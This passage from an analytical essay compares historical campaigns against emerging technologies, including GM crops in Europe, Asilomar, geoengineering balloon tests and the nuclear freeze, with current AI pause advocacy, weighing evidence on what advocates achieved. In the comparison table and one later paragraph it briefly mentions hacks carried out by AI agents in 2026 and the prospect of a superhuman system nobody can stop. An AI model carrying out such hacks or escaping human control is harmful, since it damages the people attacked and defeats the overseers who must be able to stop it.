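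The WTO's ruling didn't settle the scientific argument. The panel found that the national bans lacked proper risk assessments, but it faulted the moratorium only for causing undue delay. Its report, WTO's *European Communities* (2006), declines to say whether international law in general includes the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious danger before scientists are certain of it. Campaigners could also fairly say that countries remained free to pass strict laws on GM products, as Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* (2006) points out.

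Critics say the campaign was expensive. American industry groups put the loss to US exporters at about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS, the EU's research news service. Those groups were an interested party, and some of the lost sales presumably went to farmers in other countries. The United States also argued that Europe's example had led developing countries to restrict GM crops. If that is true, and if the crops would have raised harvests there, the campaign may have done its greatest harm to people much poorer than the Europeans it set out to protect. But those countries had their own critics of GM crops, so it is hard to know how much European campaigners were to blame.

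Harrison agrees that Europe over-regulated GM crops, but he considers the worries about AI more credible. He points out that many AI researchers have joined the protests, whereas Greenpeace and farmers led the campaign against GM crops and biotechnologists mostly stayed out of it. The researchers' involvement is a good reason to take AI campaigners more seriously, though GM campaigners won without such support.

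European opinion was slow to change. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) reported that 58% of people with a settled view still opposed GM food. Respondents said they might buy it if it were healthier or contained less pesticide, but neither a lower price nor official approval persuaded them.

The EU has recently loosened its rules for newer methods, such as gene editing, that can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from unrelated species. In 2018 its highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the GM law, which kept most of them off the market. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved a regulation that divides plants made with these methods into two groups. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, plants with a few changes that ordinary breeding could have produced will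 count as conventional once officials verify them. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label, and countries will be able to ban their cultivation.

The new rules should apply from mid-2028. They may help products such as low-gluten wheat, which offer shoppers a visible benefit that the first GM crops lacked. But Parliament insisted that plants designed to tolerate weedkiller or produce insecticide could not count as conventional. Crops with genes from unrelated species, the kind campaigners fought in 1996, remain under the old law, according to Mondaq's *How The EU Is Re-shaping The Regulation Of Gene-edited Plants*.

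## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Opponents of GM crops had about ten years to prepare before the crops reached Europe, while other advocates started decades before the danger or only after it had arrived. The table compares the AI groups with the historical cases and two more: the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on safety rules for their own research, and SPICE and SCoPEx, two university experiments related to cooling the planet. The last column is a rough judgement.

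| Case | Years ahead of expected harm | Size of effort | What advocates claimed | Trigger event | Outcome | Credit to advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's secrecy campaign, 1934–40 | About 11, from patent to Hiroshima | One physicist, later a handful | Germany might build a bomb first | Discovery of fission; the war | American physicists stopped publishing; Germany built no bomb | High for the secrecy, low for Germany's failure |
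| Atomic scientists, 1945–46 | 3–4, by their estimate of America's lead | Scientists at four main sites | Military control would start an arms race | Hiroshima | Civilian control; no international control | Substantial for the law |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980–84 | None: the weapons existed | 2.3 million signatures | Both superpowers should stop together | No single event | No freeze; arms treaties from 1987 | Some for Reagan's words, uncertain for the treaties |
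| Molecular nanotechnology, from 1986 | Decades | One institute and its donors | Assemblers were coming and society should prepare | None | Federal money went to other research | Low for their own aims |
| Bioethics, from 1969 | None: the problems had arrived | $10–20 million | Medical ethics needed outside scholars | Heart transplants; Tuskegee | Required courses and hospital committees | Probably large |
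| GM crops in Europe, 1980s–2004 | About 10 before the crops arrived | A few groups, later large ones | GM food was risky and served corporations | Mad cow disease; Dolly | Over five years without approvals | Substantial, with much luck |
| Asilomar, 1973–75 | Almost none: the research had begun | About 150 people at the main meeting | New organisms might spread disease | News of an easy way to join DNA | A short moratorium, then safety rules | High for the rules; unclear whether they prevented harm |
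| SPICE and SCoPEx, 2011–24 | Probably decades before large-scale use | Over 50 groups signed one letter | Tests would lead to dangerous use | The planned tests | Universities dropped both outdoor tests | High for one SCoPEx flight, lower for SPICE |
| Singularity Institute, from 2005 | Unknown | One small non-profit | Eight lives saved per dollar | None | A research field, and early help for AI companies | Large for the field, disputed for the companies |
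| PauseAI, from 2023 | Unknown | Under $600,000 in three years, plus volunteers | A movement must be ready before a window opens | Hacks by AI agents in 2026 | More members; no pause | Too early to judge |
| ControlAI's briefings, from 2024 | Unknown | Fewer than 15 staff | Frank briefings win over legislators | The same hacks | 125 British signatures; a bill in Parliament | High for the signatures, unclear for the bill |
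| Center for AI Policy, to 2025 | Unknown | A small staff for two years | Only Congress could overrule the companies | None | Changes to three draft bills; closure | High for the changes, with no known law |

The AI groups can't know how early they are, because the harm they fear hasn't happened. In the historical cases, starting earlier didn't reliably bring more success, as the contrast between nanotechnology and bioethics shows.

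### A search for early action

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looks for precedents for efforts to prepare for advanced AI. A good precedent would be an attempt to solve a severe, complex problem decades ahead, with little scientific support and few chances to learn from mistakes. Its main author, Rick Korzekwa, considered 20 cases for about 30 minutes each and found no clear example.

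He scored all but one of the cases from 0 to 10 on seven criteria and took a weighted average. The weights were 20 for the number of years in advance, 10 for the lack of feedback while people worked on a solution, 5 for the complexity of the prediction, 3 for the novelty of the threat, and 2 each for severity, a lack of scientific concern, and how specific the solution was to the threat. The first two criteria therefore made up about two-thirds of the total weight.

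For comparison, Korzekwa scored two cases that Katja Grace had studied in depth. Szilard's case got 7.24 and Asilomar got 5.70. The highest score among the new cases was 7.11, for efforts against antibiotic resistance. Alexander Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little penicillin might make microbes resistant to it. AI Impacts dates the first documented resistance to penicillin more than 20 years later, but doctors had reported resistant bacteria before Fleming spoke, so the 7.11 score is probably too high.

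Small differences between the scores mean little. On average, Korzekwa's high estimate for a case was 80% above his low one, and for more than half the cases the high estimate exceeded Szilard's score. A high score also doesn't show good judgement. *The Population Bomb*, in which Paul Ehrlich predicted mass famines that didn't come, scored 5.99, above Asilomar. Clair Patterson, who fought leaded petrol, scored only 3.74 because the harm had already begun.

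People in these cases usually got more feedback than Korzekwa had expected. Those preparing New Orleans for a storm like Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss could plan their mountain defences by watching other countries fight. AI Impacts suggests that feedback may be common even where people expect none, in which case people preparing for advanced AI will probably get some too. Alternatively, it suggests, AI may be a rare exception, because people may have only one chance to control a superhuman system.

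The hacks of 2026 partly support the first reading, because they gave researchers and legislators real failures to study. But people could still stop those agents, so the hacks are a limited guide to a system that nobody can stop.

### Estimates of what protests changed

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) estimated how much protests had raised the chance of various outcomes. He counted open letters and other public advocacy as protest.

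| Outcome | Increase in its probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Specific British emissions cuts, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30–60 |
| European moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE | 10–30 |
| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear treaties after the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
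| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

These are one person's judgements after two to five hours of reading per case, except for GM crops, which he studied for much longer. The ranges are useful mainly for showing where he thought protesters mattered most. His estimates are highest for decisions that one government or institution could make, or that a few governments could block, and much lower for international agreements.

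Even acting alone, the United States stood to gain far more from eliminating CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, than it would spend. DuPont, which manufactured CFCs, also expected to profit from substitutes. Governments therefore had good reasons to agree on international limits without much pressure from activists.

A campaign with a large estimated effect on the chance of an outcome didn't necessarily do a lot of good. Raising the chance of a nuclear treaty by five percentage points could be worth far more than raising the chance of cancelling a balloon flight by 60.

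### Asilomar

In June 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg at Stanford University to object to an experiment. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, explains that Berg's group might have put genes from a monkey virus into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work.

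Two years later, Herbert Boyer told a conference about an enzyme that made it much easier to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers, and in July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that everyone observed the moratorium.

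In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes them as excited about possible new drugs but terrified of creating diseases by accident. They agreed to resume most of the research under safety guidelines, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) made following the resulting rules a condition of its funding.

MIRI published Grace's study to check whether Asilomar was as successful as people sometimes claim. The scientists regulated themselves quickly and effectively, but they had advantages that AI campaigners lack. Leading researchers in the field organised the meeting, and three of them won Nobel Prizes that year or later. Grace judged the risk less novel than AI risk, because biologists already had some experience with dangerous germs and with species that people had moved between continents. The NIH could also enforce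 the rules by withholding funding.

It is less clear what the guidelines prevented. Biologists later learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, and by 2015 the guidelines put few limits on research. The absence of a disaster is therefore weak evidence that the guidelines worked. Better laboratory safety was useful anyway, and Berg considered it one of the meeting's most important results.

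### Two cancelled geoengineering experiments

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles in the stratosphere. Opponents fear it would have unpredictable effects and weaken the pressure to cut emissions. Temperatures could also rise quickly if people used it on a large scale and then stopped.

In 2011 the British researchers behind SPICE planned to pump about 150 litres of water into the air through a one-kilometre hose hanging from a balloon. They postponed the test that September after bad publicity. On the day of the postponement, the ETC Group, which had also campaigned against GM crops and nanomaterials, published an open letter that more than 50 organisations eventually signed.

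The SPICE team cancelled the test in May 2012. Cressey's *Canceled* reports that the lead scientist, Matthew Watson, included among his reasons a lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application by one of the investigators and an adviser. Most of the team had learned about the application only a year into the project. According to Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, some members worried that the patent would give opponents ammunition. The protests may therefore have contributed to the decision, even though Watson didn't blame them.

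Harvard's SCoPEx would have been the first outdoor experiment of its kind to put particles into the stratosphere, according to *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024). Its researchers first planned to test a balloon over Kiruna in northern Sweden in June 2021, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Sámi people, had never heard of the project until the ETC Group and the Indigenous Environmental Network alerted it that February (*Dimming the midnight sun?*, 2023). Within weeks, the council and three Swedish environmental groups sent an open letter demanding that the researchers cancel the flight.

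About five weeks after the letter, the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Its statement mentioned talks with stakeholders, which together with the timing strongly suggests that the opposition was decisive. Kahn and Levien (2021), in *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun*, report that the council's vice president accepted that the first flight posed limited risks but objected to where the research was leading. The council refused to meet the researchers because it didn't want to negotiate over changes to a project it opposed outright.

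The reason SCoPEx ended altogether is less clear. Its leader, Frank Keutsch, dropped it in March 2024 and said it was time to pursue other research, according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*. ETC Group (2024) called the cancellation a victory for civil society and Indigenous organisations. The victory was only partial, since Harvard will continue to study solar geoengineering, according to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*.

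### Universities and companies

Companies may be harder to stop than universities. Harvard had appointed outside advisers to review SCoPEx, depended on a Swedish partner to launch the balloon and had no product to sell. A company has investors who want their money back, and it can often move to a friendlier country. According to *Dimming the midnight sun?*, Indigenous groups have learned that they have very little influence once strong economic interests are at stake, so they try to stop projects early.

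Two geoengineering companies have continued despite opposition. Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022, and stopped working there after the government said it would ban geoengineering. The company was still in business in December 2026, with 13 months of cash left (Kloosterman, 2026, *What happened to Make Sunsets?*). Stardust, which hopes to sell its technology to governments, had raised $75 million by September 2026 (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*), so opposition hasn't scared off all investors. But Stardust has tested its particles only in the laboratory, according to La Capital's *Una empresa ofrece salvar al planeta del calentamiento global*, so it has not yet shown that it can work outdoors over public objections.

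Harrison suggests that the best time for AI protests may have been the 2010s, when he thinks universities dominated AI research. That opportunity was probably shorter than he implies, since Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Campaigners can also defeat companies indirectly, as opponents of GM crops did by persuading supermarkets and environment ministers. AI companies likewise depend on others for land and electricity, and American voters have opposed data centres in local ballots. But a company that loses one site can build on another, so local victories may do little to slow AI development.

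### The campaigns nobody remembers

Successful campaigns are more likely to leave records. Suppose 100 groups give early warnings and ten of them change policy. If historians write about nine of the ten successes and nine of the 90 failures, readers will find 18 cases and a success rate of 50%, although the true rate is 10%.

The methods used to collect these cases gave little protection against this bias. AI Impacts searched the internet, asked friends and colleagues, and offered a bounty for leads. Harrison looked for technologies where protests might have made a difference, and Muehlhauser favoured fields with good written histories. Szilard and Asilomar attracted attention partly because people already cited them as successes.

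People also forget warnings that proved wrong, which makes early warnings look more reliable than they are. AI Impacts included *The Population Bomb* and preparations for religious apocalypses, but thought they would be harder to learn from because the forecasts were so far from reality. But donors have to choose between warnings before they know which are right, so they need to know how convincing the false ones looked at the time.

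When a precaution prevents harm, people may make the opposite mistake and decide that the danger was imaginary. Programmers fixed many computer date errors before 2000, and some people later dismissed the whole problem as a hoax.

AI Impacts wants to know whether successful early efforts are rare because few people try or because most attempts fail. The best way to find out would be to start with a list of efforts compiled before anyone knew the results. For instance, the ETC Group's 2003 report on nanotechnology described five organisations watching the field, and a historian could trace what each achieved.

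The ETC Group's campaigns are another small sample. The group failed to halt nanomaterials, which had commercial and government backing, but both university experiments it opposed ended. It made similar demands each time, so the difference probably had more to do with its opponents than with its skill.

### Allies with the power to act

The most successful advocates usually persuaded decision-makers who could act without needing many others to agree. Five governments could block GM approvals, the NIH could refuse to fund unsafe research, and the Swedish Space Corporation could call off a balloon flight. The nuclear freeze had millions of supporters but needed both superpowers to agree.

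A treaty to pause AI has the same difficulty as the freeze, because the campaigners' allies in Congress and Parliament can't impose one. The agreement on CFCs shows that governments can jointly restrict a profitable technology, though it helped that the largest manufacturer could sell a replacement. AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell if governments stop them from building more capable models.

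Bioethicists and atomic scientists helped create new institutions as well as block things. Both groups advised officials who already had decisions to make, an advantage Drexler lacked.

### Readiness before a trigger event

GM campaigners were ready when mad cow disease made Europeans distrust food regulators. Other advocates succeeded with much less preparation. The atomic scientists organised in the months after Hiroshima, and the Saami Council sent its letter within weeks of learning about SCoPEx.

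Both efforts built on existing groups, though. The Manhattan Project had already brought the scientists together, the ETC Group had opposed SCoPEx since 2015, and the Saami Council had long defended Indigenous rights at the United Nations. An advocate who can quickly alert an established group with more influence may therefore not need a large organisation devoted to one danger.

Preparation didn't help everyone. Foresight was ready long before Congress took up nanotechnology, and PauseAI was ready for the surge of interest in 2026, but neither got the main policy it wanted.

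### Relations with experts

The advocates at Asilomar were themselves experts in the field. Other biologists had reason to listen to colleagues who were ready to delay their own experiments, and the organisers knew which precautions a laboratory could follow. Drexler, by contrast, had to persuade chemists as an outsider to their field.

Opponents of a technology can succeed without expert support, as the GM campaigners did. David Keith, one of the Harvard researchers, said most climate scientists disagreed with the Saami Council about the dangers of SCoPEx. A minister or a space company can refuse permission without resolving a scientific dispute.

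A pause on AI would need some of each kind of support. Legislators could ban a type of AI system without agreement among researchers, but they would need technical help to define the ban and detect cheating. The AI researchers who have joined the campaign should be able to help draft the rules and check compliance, even if they don't persuade a government to adopt the rules.

### Perverse results

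Warnings sometimes speed up a technology by drawing attention to its power, as those of Szilard and the Singularity Institute may have done. Scientists who restrict their own research can also attract outside restrictions. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH during much of the dispute over recombinant DNA, describes about five years of conflict after Asilomar, in which legislators drafted bills to control laboratories and opponents asked courts to forbid the experiments. He saw these efforts as a threat to scientific freedom, but anyone who thought the Asilomar guidelines were too weak might have welcomed them.

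If only the most careful people stop, others may carry on. *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment* (Temple, 2024) quotes Gernot Wagner, an economist who once helped run Harvard's geoengineering programme, warning that when responsible researchers withdraw, they leave room for "irresponsible actors with all sorts of crazy ideas". Make Sunsets released its first balloons the year after the Saami Council's letter, and Stardust's founders started their company in 2023.

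That sequence doesn't show that stopping SCoPEx helped the companies, because interest in geoengineering was growing anyway as the planet warmed. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people attended a summit in October 2026, and links the renewed interest to the failure to limit warming to 1.5 degrees.

The same problem could arise if protesters persuaded only the most cautious AI company to stop. Its competitors would take its customers and might hire its staff. PauseAI tries to avoid this by asking for a treaty that would bind every company, but a treaty requires agreement between governments, which the campaigners in these cases found hardest to get.
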